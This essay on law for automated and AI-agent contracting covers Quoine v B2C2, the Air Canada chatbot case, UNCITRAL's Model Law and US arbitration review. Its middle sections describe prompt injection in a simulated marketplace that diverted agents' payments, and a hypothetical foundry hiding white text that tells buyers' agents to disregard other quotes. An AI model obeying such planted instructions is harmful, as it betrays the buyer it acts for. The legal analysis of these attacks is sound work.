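On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update this program, which then had no outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning because its error notifications were off. By 19 April very few orders were left.

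Two users, the firm Pulsar and the trader Yu Tomita, had borrowed ether from Quoine. The platform regularly calculated what that ether would cost at the prices then on offer, to check whether they could repay. With so few offers left, the cost rose sharply. The platform flagged both borrowers as at risk of default and began buying ether for them at the best price available, however high.

The best price soon came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software based its own prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that the software would stall if the exchange ever had too few orders, so he had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The going rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

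In 13 trades, B2C2's software sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the going rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. The platform settled the trades automatically without checking whether the borrowers could afford them. The platform sold about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had only about 13.5 bitcoin. The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the payments, and B2C2 sued.

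### Why the exchange could not reverse the trades

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". Quoine argued that this bound only its users, but the court found no such limit in the wording, so reversing the trades was a breach of contract. Quoine also wasn't a party to the trades, which were contracts between B2C2 and the two borrowers. It had only supplied the marketplace.

Quoine also pointed to its warning, in a risk statement on its website, that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". It had posted the statement about a month before the trades without telling users that its terms had changed. Another clause let Quoine change its terms without notice, but the court held that users still needed a reasonable way to find out about changes. The warning would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered prices that the system had miscalculated, and B2C2's software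 had offered exactly the price Boonen had chosen.

Quoine's last argument about its terms was that the contract contained an unwritten right to reverse trades at abnormal prices. The court refused to add a right that contradicted the written terms. It also rejected the idea that Quoine, as the marketplace operator, could review the merits of other people's bargains and cancel those that failed a test of "reasonableness".

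### Whose mistake it was, and who knew about it

Quoine might still have had an excuse for reversing the trades if, under the law of mistake, they had never been valid contracts. Singapore has two sets of rules for a mistake by one party, one from the common law and the other from equity, a more flexible body of law that courts developed to prevent unjust results.

| | Common law | Equity |
|---|---|---|
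| What the mistake must concern | A basic term of the contract | A basic term, and possibly more (the court left this open) |
| What the other party must have known | It actually knew of the mistake, or shut its eyes to it | It knew or ought to have known |
| Bad conduct by the other party | Not necessary | Necessary |
| Result | There was never a contract | A court may set the contract aside |

The first row draws on *Smith v Hughes*, an 1871 English case in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats and said he had thought they were old. The sale stands if the seller merely knows that the buyer believes the oats are old, but the buyer can get out of the contract if the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller is promising old oats, because that mistake is about what the contract requires.

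The majority put the two borrowers in the first position. The platform had placed orders on their behalf to buy at the best available price, and they got that price. Their mistake was to assume that the platform would work properly.

In case it was wrong about this, the majority also considered what B2C2 had known. Quoine argued that the court should imagine the traders meeting face to face on 19 April, and that B2C2 would then have seen at once that something was wrong. The majority called this artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results.

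B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output. The majority therefore considered what its programmer knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. If Boonen had discovered on 18 April that the exchange was broken and left his software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted.

The courts had to decide whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The trial judge found that he did not. Boonen mainly wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 in an unusual market. He had already cut the price from 50 bitcoin to 10, and he never considered borrowers whom the platform might force to buy. The judge called his choice opportunistic but not sinister, and the majority agreed.

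The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's approach, arguing that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. The majority answered that the programmer need only have the type of mistake in mind. A trader who programmed absurd offers hoping that somebody else's software would malfunction could still lose the profit.

Even so, a programmer who never considers why anyone would accept his price is better off under the rule than one who does. Equity reduces this advantage by also taking into account what the first programmer ought to have known, but the other side must then prove bad conduct as well.

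### The dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have let the reversal stand. He agreed that Quoine's terms gave it no right to cancel and that the common-law rule on mistake didn't apply. But he thought the test in equity should be how a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have viewed the trades.

At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". To Mance, computers were "outworkers, not overlords", and the email was his best evidence that anyone who looked at the trades would see the mistake. The majority thought the email came too late to show what Boonen had known before the trades, and added that a man who had planned to exploit a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way.

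He also argued that the majority's test is almost impossible to meet. To meet it, Boonen would have had to foresee this particular breakdown or believe that nobody could ever have a sound reason to pay 10 bitcoin. In an ordinary case, a court considers the state of the market on the day of the contract. If a seller quotes a price per pound for goods that usually sell by the piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice the mistake. A programmer working months in advance doesn't know what the market will be like on the day of the trade.

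Quoine had been careless, but Mance didn't think this should decide the case. He reasoned that the court would have faced the same question if a mouse had eaten through the cable that brought in outside prices and nobody had been at fault. He would have protected innocent third parties by letting a court refuse to undo a trade if one of them had since bought the bitcoin. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of it before Quoine reversed the trades, but nobody argued that the trades should stand for that reason.

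Mance's test is easy to apply to a price 250 times too high when nothing unusual has happened in the market. It would be harder to apply if the pump firm's agent paid $27,000 for castings that usually cost $18,000, because the agent might have malfunctioned or steel might have been scarce that week. The foundry could not be sure its contract would stand until a court decided what a reasonable trader would have thought. The majority's rule avoids that uncertainty, but it also lets B2C2 keep a windfall that Boonen never expected.

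An exchange can avoid much of this conflict by publishing a limit in advance. It might reserve the right to cancel, within an hour, any trade at more than ten times the market price. Anyone could then check whether an override was allowed without deciding what the right price was. American stock exchanges have long had rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" trades. Quoine had tried to give itself a similar power but hadn't properly told its users.

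The trial judge expected the law to develop for computers that might have minds of their own. The majority's approach would need adjusting for an AI agent built on a language model, because such an agent can respond differently to the same request and the company that trained the model knows nothing about the pump firm's castings. A court could instead look at what the manager knew when she instructed the agent and while she left it running, since the Singapore Court of Appeal also counted the knowledge of the person running a program.

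### Air Canada's chatbot

Software can also mislead the person it deals with. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page where Air Canada stated that it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for a total of 1,630.36 Canadian dollars, and Air Canada later refused a partial refund.

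*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims tribunal. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

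Moffatt won on the ground of negligent misrepresentation, which covers a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. The tribunal awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. Moffatt didn't have to show that anyone at the airline knew the chatbot's answer was false, whereas Quoine lost because it couldn't prove that the programmer knew of a mistake. Moffatt received compensation, but the ticket purchases remained valid.

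### What legislation lets a party undo

Neither outcome depended on legislation about automated contracts. The United States has had such rules since 1999, when the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states, completed the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. Nearly every state has adopted it. Under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms.

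Section 10 deals with errors. Suppose the pump firm's manager uses a foundry's automated website and orders 1,000 castings instead of 100 by mistake. If the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can escape the order, provided she promptly tells the foundry, takes reasonable steps to return anything she has received, and has not benefited from it. The foundry cannot remove this right in its terms, but it can avoid the problem by adding a confirmation page.

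The manager would have a weaker case if her AI agent had entered the 1,000. This part of section 10 covers an error "made by the individual", and a confirmation page is little help if the agent confirms its own mistake. Section 10 also covers messages that change in transmission, such as an order for 100 that arrives as 1,000. If the pump firm had followed an agreed procedure for detecting such changes, and the foundry missed the change because it had not, the pump firm could escape the order. The Act leaves other errors to the parties' contract and to general law, including the law of mistake.

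Countries can also choose to enact the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted in 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the law with a guide for legislators. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

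A court may identify that person by considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The pump firm could not disown an order merely because another company had built its agent. The firm might still have a claim against that company, but the Model Law leaves such claims to other rules.

Article 8 then offers a limited escape. The other party may not rely on an automated action if both of these conditions hold:

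- the party whose system acted could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 covers programming errors, interference by outsiders, and systems that work as designed but still produce a surprising result. Some people who worked on the Model Law thought a special rule was unnecessary and feared that it might interfere with national contract law, so UNCITRAL made the article optional.

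Quoine might have had a better chance under article 8. Pulsar had never contemplated trades at such prices, and by morning Boonen knew that something had gone badly wrong. But the article doesn't specify when the other party must have known. If it must have known at the time of the trade, B2C2 could again reply that nobody was watching. If what it knew when it later insisted on keeping the benefit also counts, the email would have been strong evidence against B2C2.

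The parties can also agree to exclude article 8, and a court might have read Quoine's promise that trades were irreversible as such an agreement. The commission considered telling courts to look for a party's state of mind in how its system was designed and put into use, much as the majority had done in Singapore, but decided to leave this to judges.

The European Law Institute, which proposes improvements to European law, adopted model rules in 2025 for consumers who make contracts through digital assistants. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. The institute had not approved the draft of 28 May. Agreed terms could settle in advance some questions that article 8 leaves to a court. For example, the pump firm and a foundry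 could agree that either may cancel within a day if the price is more than 20% higher than in the previous order.

### What happened when AI agents traded with one another

Boonen's software followed fixed rules, but an AI agent also has to interpret what sellers write. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft Research, studied this in a simulated market where AI agents acted for 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent received a request, such as a meal with certain dishes, then searched for businesses, messaged them and paid. The customers were simulated too, so no human customer could review a deal or notice a bad one.

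The best models came close to the best possible results for their customers when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did worse when they had to search for themselves. Their agents also tended to take the first acceptable offer, so replying quickly gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than offering better quality did.

The researchers then let some businesses cheat. These businesses invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or used prompt injection, which means inserting text that tells the customer's agent to ignore its instructions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them all. But when the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or on either of two smaller models, prompt injection diverted every payment to the cheating business. Newer models may resist better, but in this test a customer's protection depended heavily on which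 model the agent used.

In *Project Deal*, Anthropic ran a one-week market where staff in its San Francisco office traded their belongings, with AI agents representing both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace*, each of the 69 participants had a budget of $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate.

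VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the agents handled more than 500 items and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants gave their input mainly in the interview, and the agents negotiated and closed the deals.

Some agents ran on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, and others on the weaker Haiku. Opus agents completed about two more deals on average. They also earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Both price differences were more than a tenth of the average deal value of about $22. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

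These were colleagues trading small things in one office, and a firm buying castings would probably check prices more carefully. But the firm would find it just as hard to judge a deal without knowing what a better agent would have achieved, and a right to cancel bad deals would be of little use if it couldn't recognise them.

### When deceiving an agent should undo the deal

Having the weaker negotiator doesn't give a principal a reason to cancel a contract. If the pump firm's agent pays $500 too much because the foundry has a better model, the firm is in the same position as one that sent an inexperienced buyer. The foundry also shouldn't lose the order because it replied first. It may have known that AI agents favour quick replies, but it didn't lie, and buyers benefit from quick replies too.

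At the other extreme, a forged strength certificate would have deceived an experienced human buyer, and a court has little reason to treat the foundry more leniently because a program read the certificate.

Prompt injection falls between these cases and fits the existing rules badly. Suppose a foundry hides white text on its white quote page, telling AI agents to disregard all other quotes. The pump firm's agent obeys and orders castings for $21,000 that it could have bought elsewhere for $18,000. A human buyer would not have seen the text, and would have ignored it if she had. If courts asked only whether a reasonable person would have been deceived, the foundry would keep the order.

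The usual legal definition of fraud also requires a false statement, and an instruction is neither true nor false. The common-law rule in *Quoine* may not help the firm either, because the agent made no mistake about the price. It agreed to pay $21,000, and the foundry charged that amount.

Yet the case for undoing this deal is stronger than in *Quoine*. Boonen set his price to keep his software running, while the foundry wrote its hidden line to stop the agent from comparing quotes. The majority in *Quoine* asked what the programmer intended, and the foundry's intent would count heavily against it. The firm might then get relief in equity if a court accepted that the mistake need not concern a term of the contract, which the Singapore Court of Appeal left undecided.

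Article 8 also seems to fit, because the firm did not expect its agent to ignore the other quotes and the foundry knew that. But the firm must show that it could not reasonably have expected the agent's action. As prompt injection becomes better known, the foundry will find it easier to argue that the firm should have expected it. A legislature could close this gap by barring a party from relying on an action that it caused by manipulating the other side's system, even if the action was foreseeable.

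Such a rule would focus on what the seller did rather than how easily the agent was fooled. A buyer could still have to pay a plainly stated delivery charge that its agent overlooked. A foundry could still address AI agents openly, for example by publishing its prices in a format they can read easily.

A seller's AI agent may also invent an award without being told to, in which case there would be no dishonest programmer to find. *Moffatt* suggests that the buyer could still get compensation if the seller had been careless about what its software told customers. English and Singapore law also generally let a buyer cancel a contract over a false statement the seller believed, although a court may award damages instead. The buyer would have to show that the statement influenced the purchase, which could mean reconstructing why an AI agent chose one seller over another.

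Cancellation alone may not deter a seller who does this deliberately. Suppose the hidden line earns the foundry an extra $3,000 an order, and one buyer in five discovers it and cancels. Ignoring other costs, the foundry gains an average of $2,400 per order. The trick would become unprofitable only if the foundry lost more than $12,000 each time a buyer caught it.

If courts treated hidden instructions as strictly as English law treats bribes, the pump firm could cancel without proving that it had overpaid. It would still have to prove that the line was there, and the foundry could delete it the day after the order, so the firm's agent would need to keep a copy of every page it had read, including text hidden from human readers.

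## Arbitration: final awards and the grounds for setting them aside

Suppose the foundry denies that it hid any text on its quote page and demands its $21,000. If the two companies' contract provides for arbitration, a private decision-maker called an arbitrator will settle the dispute instead of a court. The companies choose the arbitrator, or agree on how to choose one, and can largely design the procedure. The arbitrator's decision, called an award, binds both companies, and a court can turn it into a judgment and enforce it.

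An arbitrator therefore has two principals with opposite interests. The losing company will often want to override the award against the winner's wishes, so a court has to decide whether the award stands. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires the court to confirm the award, even if the arbitrator decided the case wrongly, unless the court finds one of a few listed defects.

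The U.S. Code's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024) contains the Act's four grounds for setting aside an award:

- a party obtained the award by corruption, fraud or "undue means";
- an arbitrator was corrupt or showed "evident partiality";
- the arbitrators were guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear relevant evidence, that harmed a party's rights;
- the arbitrators exceeded their powers, or used them so imperfectly that they made no final decision.

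These closely match the four grounds on which the pump firm might undo one of its agent's orders.

### Fraud and partiality

In September 2026 a federal court in Florida set aside a $48 million arbitration award because of fraud (Katten, *Fraud Proves To Be A Viable Ground For Vacating An Entire Arbitration*, 2026). In December 2013 a company that manages prescription drug benefits had agreed to pay a discount-card company $4.40 each time a customer used its card, with the same rate for any similar card business the card company acquired later. Eight days after signing, the card company announced that it had acquired one. The benefits company grew suspicious and ended the contract, and the card company claimed nearly $350 million.

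The date of the acquisition mattered, and the arbitrator doubted the card company's evidence about it enough to raise the possibility of fraud, but still ruled in the company's favour. A separate lawsuit in Colorado then forced the release of hundreds of records that had not been disclosed in the arbitration, some of which contradicted the testimony.

To set the award aside, the benefits company had to show by clear and convincing evidence that there was fraud, that reasonable diligence would not have exposed it in time, and that it materially related to an issue in the arbitration. The second requirement is the hardest for a trusting party to meet. The benefits company met it because it had repeatedly demanded the missing records, asked the arbitrator to order their release and subpoenaed a third party. It didn't have to prove that the outcome would have been different without the fraud.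 The hidden records directly undermined only $31 million of the award, but the court cancelled all of it and refused to order a new hearing.

Partiality is harder to define. In *Commonwealth Coatings* (1968), the Supreme Court set aside an award because an arbitrator had not disclosed that a company on one side had paid him about $12,000 in consulting fees over several years. Nobody accused him of favouring it. In *Merit Insurance v. Leatherby* (1983), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an award by an arbitrator who had once worked under the winning company's president, in a job that had ended 14 years earlier.

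The appeals courts still apply different tests for partiality. The Second Circuit, in New York, asks whether a reasonable person would have to conclude that the arbitrator was partial. When an arbitrator has failed to disclose a fact, the Ninth Circuit asks only whether that fact creates a reasonable impression of partiality. *Justices Asked To Clarify Arbitrator Bias Vacatur Rule* (Simson, 2026) reports that a losing party asked the Supreme Court in July to clarify the standard. The arbitrator in that case had not disclosed an earlier censure over improper campaign contributions.

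An arbitrator's other work for the same parties may not be enough to set aside an award. The Illinois State Bar Association's *UNITE HERE Local 1 v. Magnificent Mile Hotel Management, LLC* (2026) summarises a labour case in which a hotel objected that the arbitrator was already hearing another dispute between it and the union. The Seventh Circuit found nothing improper and let his award stand.

### Misconduct in the procedure

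Sarah Hinkes sued her employer for discrimination. The court paused the lawsuit for arbitration, and she lost in arbitration. She complained that the arbitrator had accepted documents the employer had not disclosed before the hearing, and second-hand accounts of comments by someone neither side had listed as a witness.

In *Hinkes v. Sunera Technologies, Inc.* (May 2026), the Seventh Circuit was willing to assume that the arbitrator had made a mistake, but it still upheld the award. This was because the Act lets courts set aside an award when the arbitrator refuses to hear relevant evidence, and Hinkes was complaining that hers had heard too much. The courts' rules of evidence don't apply in arbitration, and people often choose it to avoid them.

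Arbitrators also have wide discretion over the timetable. The Ninth Circuit (2026) upheld an award by an arbitrator who had refused a party's third request to postpone a hearing. An award is more likely to be set aside if the arbitrator relied on material that a party never had a chance to answer. Katten lists a July 2026 case in which a federal court in Washington State set aside an award based on evidence that the arbitrator had not shared.

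### An arbitrator who may be wrong about the contract

Losing parties often try to present an arbitrator's mistake as an excess of powers, arguing that the arbitrator had no power to order what the contract didn't allow. If courts accepted this argument, every misreading of a contract would be a ground for setting aside the award.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Oxford Health Plans LLC v. Sutter* (2013) largely ruled out that argument. John Sutter, a paediatrician, claimed that the insurer Oxford had underpaid him and other doctors. His contract barred any "civil action" in court and sent "all such disputes" to arbitration. Both sides asked the arbitrator to decide whether this allowed Sutter to bring a class action, a single case on behalf of all the doctors. The arbitrator decided that it did, reasoning that the clause sent to arbitration everything it barred from court, and that a class action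 is one form of civil action.

Oxford reasonably replied that the clause sent "disputes" to arbitration and that a class action is only a procedure for handling them. It also relied on *Stolt-Nielsen* (2010), in which the Supreme Court set aside an award allowing class arbitration. But the parties in *Stolt-Nielsen* had told the arbitrators that they had never reached any agreement on class arbitration, so the arbitrators had no agreement to interpret and had imposed their own idea of good policy.

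Sutter's arbitrator had read the contract twice and given reasons based on its words. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this was enough for the decision to stand. A judge may ask only whether the arbitrator was at least arguably interpreting the contract, and if so the interpretation stands "however good, bad, or ugly". Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the opinion, declined to say whether the arbitrator's interpretation was correct. Justice Samuel Alito wrote separately that he would have had little trouble finding it wrong if he had been free to decide the matter afresh.

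The result depended on Oxford's agreement to let the arbitrator decide whether the contract allowed class arbitration. Courts normally decide whether a valid arbitration agreement exists and whether it covers a given kind of dispute, unless the parties have clearly left those questions to the arbitrator. Without its agreement, Oxford might have argued that class arbitration was also a question for a court. The other doctors had not agreed to let the arbitrator decide it, and Alito doubted that the award could bind them.

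A court is more likely to set aside an award if the arbitrator ignored a clear instruction. In *USAA Savings Bank v. Goff*, a Seventh Circuit panel split two to one over such a case, with Judge Kirsch (2026) writing for the majority. The bank had closed Michael Goff's credit card account and given him conflicting reasons. The arbitrator found that he had lost nothing, yet awarded him $10,000 in punitive damages, plus $77,428 for his lawyers. The contract required her to review any punitive damages before they became final and explain the result in writing. She refused because the American Arbitration Association's rules barred her from deciding a claim twice, but the contract took priority over those rules.

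The majority held that the arbitrator had disregarded the contract instead of interpreting it, and sent the case back to her. The dissenting judge thought she had arguably interpreted the clause as requiring notice and a fair hearing, both of which the bank had received. The majority's view is hard to reconcile with *Oxford Health* if it lets judges treat any sufficiently bad interpretation as a failure to interpret. It is easier to defend as a ruling that a required review never took place, because a court can check that without deciding how much Goff deserved.

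### Corrections and the three-month limit

Under section 11 of the Act, a court can correct an award instead of cancelling it. Suppose the arbitrator finds that the pump firm owes the foundry for 200 castings at $90 each and writes $180,000 instead of $18,000. The court can fix that figure, but it must leave the award alone if the mistake was using a price of $90 when the right price was $80. Section 11 also allows a court to correct a mistaken description of a person or thing, remove a ruling on a matter that nobody submitted, and repair defects of form that don't affect the merits.

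Under *9 U.S.C. § 12* (2024), a losing party that wants to challenge an award must notify the other side within three months after the award is filed or delivered. The winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award under section 9, so a loser who waits for that request may be too late to object.

The three-month deadline is short if the defect was hidden. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), a company lost an arbitration and discovered roughly four years later that the panel's chair had falsely claimed to be a lawyer. The Ninth Circuit set the award aside, holding that courts may extend the deadline in exceptional circumstances. A party that discovers a forged certificate a year after the award would need a similar extension, and would probably have to show that it could not reasonably have discovered the forgery sooner.

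### Hall Street v Mattel

The toy company Mattel rented a manufacturing site in Oregon from Hall Street Associates. The lease required the tenant to cover the landlord's costs if it or earlier tenants had broken environmental laws. In 1998, tests of the site's well found high levels of an industrial chemical, apparently discharged between 1951 and 1980. When Mattel gave notice in 2001 that it would end the lease, Hall Street sued. A judge ruled that Mattel could leave, and the companies agreed to let an arbitrator decide who would pay for the cleanup.

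They wanted protection against a bad decision, however. Their agreement required the federal district court to overturn or correct the award if the arbitrator's findings of fact lacked substantial evidence or the "conclusions of law are erroneous". The judge approved the agreement and entered it as a court order. The case then went back and forth:

| Who decided | In whose favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
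| Arbitrator | Mattel | Oregon's drinking-water law protected human health, so it was not an environmental law under the lease |
| District court | Hall Street | That was a legal error |
| Arbitrator, again | Hall Street | He followed the court's view of the law |
| District court | Hall Street | The new award was sound, apart from the interest |
| Ninth Circuit, 2004 | Mattel | Parties cannot add grounds for review by contract |
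| District court | Hall Street | The first award read the lease so implausibly that the arbitrator had exceeded his powers |
| Ninth Circuit, 2006 | Mattel | Implausibility is not a listed ground |

The federal appeals courts disagreed about whether parties could agree to wider judicial review of an award. Four had enforced such agreements, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards* (2008). In March 2008, in *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the grounds in sections 10 and 11 of the Federal Arbitration Act are the only ones available to anyone using the Act's streamlined procedure.

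Justice David Souter relied mainly on the Act's wording. A court "must" confirm an award unless one of the listed exceptions applies, which leaves no obvious room for others. The section on appointing arbitrators, by contrast, tells courts to use the parties' own method and supplies another only if theirs is missing or fails. Congress therefore made it explicit when it wanted parties to be able to replace a rule.

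Souter added that the listed grounds concern extreme conduct such as corruption and fraud, so even if a court could add to the list, an ordinary legal mistake would be too different to include. He also feared that full appeals would turn arbitration into the first stage of a longer court case. Hall Street's supporters predicted that companies would abandon arbitration without wider review, while one of Mattel's supporters predicted that they would abandon the courts if wider review were allowed. Souter said the Court didn't know who was right.

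Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, replied that Congress passed the Act to make courts enforce arbitration agreements, and that the majority was refusing to enforce one. Before 1925, courts would have let parties reserve questions of law for a judge. Stevens thought the short list was meant to protect arbitration from hostile judges, and saw no reason to use it to override the parties' own agreement. He argued that a list of grounds that must always be available does not settle whether the parties may add to it. Justice Stephen Breyer largely agreed, and would have ordered the lower court to enforce the award in Hall Street's favour.

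The dissent better describes what these two companies wanted. They had lawyers, a judge's approval and a clear clause, and they were willing to trade some speed for accuracy. The case's history also lends some support to Souter's fear, although much of the delay came from uncertainty about whether the clause was valid.

The ruling left open other ways to get wider review. The Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could consider whether the judge's power to manage his own cases justified the clause. It also said that state law might allow wider review, and the highest courts of California and Texas later held that their states' laws did. Parties can also agree to appeal to a second panel of arbitrators. The American Arbitration Association has offered such appeals since 2013, for serious legal errors and clearly mistaken findings of fact.

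### When an arbitrator knowingly ignores the law

Hall Street also relied on a remark in *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), in which the Supreme Court contrasted an arbitrator's mistakes about the law with "manifest disregard" of it. Lower courts had treated manifest disregard as another ground for setting awards aside. An arbitrator would manifestly disregard the law by writing that it limits the foundry's damages to $10,000, then awarding $50,000 because the limit is unfair. Misreading the limit as $50,000 would only be a mistake.

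It is unclear whether manifest disregard of the law is still a ground for setting aside an award. Souter suggested that the phrase might have referred to a new ground or merely to those already in section 10. Judge Richard Posner had complained in 1994 that the phrase was "superfluous and confusing" if it meant that arbitrators had exceeded their powers (quoted in Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Curious Case of Manifest Disregard of the Law*, 2010).

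According to Troutman's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify ‘Manifest Disregard’ as a Standard* (2026), the Fifth Circuit no longer accepts manifest disregard of the law as a separate ground for setting aside an award. The Ninth Circuit requires proof that the arbitrator stated the law correctly and then disregarded it. The Second Circuit requires proof that the arbitrators knew a clear rule controlled the outcome and willfully refused to apply it.

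The Eighth Circuit used the doctrine more broadly in 2025. Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, had offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that his computer files did not contain data from the November 2020 election. Lindell had repeatedly claimed that the files were in the format used for recording internet traffic as it happens, and Robert Zeidman showed that they were not. Three arbitrators awarded Zeidman the prize, reasoning that only data recorded in that format could come from the election itself. The appeals court overturned the award because the contest rules never mentioned the format, so the arbitrators had added a term of their own.

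The trial judge had thought that the arbitrators were at least arguably interpreting the rules, which under *Oxford Health* should have been enough to uphold the award. In January 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zeidman's appeal. How well an award withstands a challenge in the United States therefore still depends partly on where the arbitration takes place.

*Beyond the Text* (Rosenthal, MacKinnon and Gonzalez, 2026) identifies public policy as the other ground that losing parties often invoke although the Act doesn't list it. A Connecticut court relied on public policy in August to set aside an award about a non-compete agreement.

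### Awards abroad and appeals in England

If the foundry wins an award in London and the pump firm's assets are in Ohio, the foundry needs an American court to enforce it. The New York Convention of 1958, which more than 170 countries have joined, limits the reasons for refusing. Under Article V, the losing party can resist by proving that:

- a party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid;
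- it had no proper notice or could not present its case;
- the award decided matters outside the scope of what the parties had submitted;
- the choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from the parties' agreement, or from local law if they had none;
- the award is not yet binding, or a court in the country where it was made has set it aside or suspended it.

The enforcing court can also refuse on its own initiative if its law doesn't allow arbitration of that subject, or if enforcement would violate its country's public policy. The list doesn't name fraud or bias, which courts usually consider under public policy or the procedural grounds. A mistake of law is not a ground for refusal. A refusal in Ohio doesn't cancel the award, so the foundry could still try to enforce it against assets elsewhere.

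The *Arbitration Act 1996* gives courts in England more power to review awards. Parties can challenge an award for lack of jurisdiction under section 67 or serious irregularity under section 68, and they cannot exclude either section. Section 69 also allows an appeal on a question of English law unless the parties have opted out, so a clause like the one in *Hall Street* would be largely unnecessary in London.

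Unless both sides consent, the losing party needs the court's permission to bring this appeal. The arbitrator must have been asked to decide the question, and the answer must substantially affect a party's rights. On the facts as the arbitrator found them, the decision must be obviously wrong or, if the question is of general public importance, at least open to serious doubt. The court must also find it just to step in even though the parties chose arbitration. Many commercial parties cannot bring this appeal because they waive it by agreeing to the standard rules of the International Chamber of Commerce or the London Court of International Arbitration.

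### Whether the list should be short

The economic case for a short list of grounds rests first on the cost of reviewing awards that were right. Suppose that arbitrators get one $100,000 dispute in ten wrong, the loser always appeals, an appeal costs the two sides $30,000 in total, and judges never err. The parties to ten disputes would then spend $300,000 to correct one award. Without an appeal, that mistake would have sent $100,000 to the wrong company rather than destroyed it. Two firms that are equally likely to benefit from an arbitrator's mistake can therefore sensibly give up appeals in advance, much as a government can gain by giving up control of interest rates.

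A permission requirement like section 69's lowers the cost of correcting a bad award. If asking for permission costs $5,000 and the judge grants permission to challenge only the bad award, correcting it costs $80,000. That makes some merits review affordable, though real judges would let through challenges to a few sound awards and refuse some challenges to bad ones.

Errors also matter more when they repeat. If an arbitrator misreads a warranty clause that the foundry uses in 500 contracts, the foundry may change how it treats every customer. Private awards don't bind later arbitrators, and people outside the case may never see them. Lord Thomas, then the most senior judge in England and Wales, warned in 2016 that sending so many commercial disputes to arbitration was depriving the courts of cases they use to develop the law.

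A loser may also find a large award hard to accept when no court will examine it fully. In *JPMorgan Can't Scrap $4.25M Award Over Super Bowl Food*, Atkins (2026) reports on a wealth manager whom JPMorgan fired for expensing $642.40 of party food. He won $4.25 million in arbitration. In September a federal judge mostly upheld the award but acknowledged that the bank had raised "serious challenges" to it. The usual reply is that a bank with good lawyers knew this could happen when it agreed to arbitrate.

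That reply is much weaker for consumers. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported on a survey of credit card customers. Among those whose contracts required arbitration, fewer than 7% realised that they could not sue the card company in court. The rest can hardly have chosen to trade accuracy for speed.

Courts can reject the worst clauses before arbitration begins. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Harris v. W6LS, Inc* (2026) describes a high-interest loan contract that required the arbitrator to apply a nonexistent body of law, which the lenders could invent as they pleased. The Seventh Circuit found that the borrower and lenders had never really agreed, and refused to send the case to arbitration. But a customer who didn't read an ordinary clause is usually still bound by it.

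Merits review of awards would not help most of these customers. Few people would pay for an appeal over a disputed $300 fee, but a company facing the same claim from thousands of customers might. After Goff won $10,000, the bank went to court. The bank had also written a second review of punitive damages into the contract, a protection its customers would seldom need.

Some legislatures have instead restricted which disputes a standard contract can send to arbitration. In England, an arbitration clause doesn't bind a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. Since 2022, American law has let people take sexual harassment or assault claims to court even if they signed an arbitration agreement beforehand. They can still choose arbitration once they know what the dispute is about.

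## Arbitrators who rely on AI: the Quebec annulment and the AAA's AI Arbitrator

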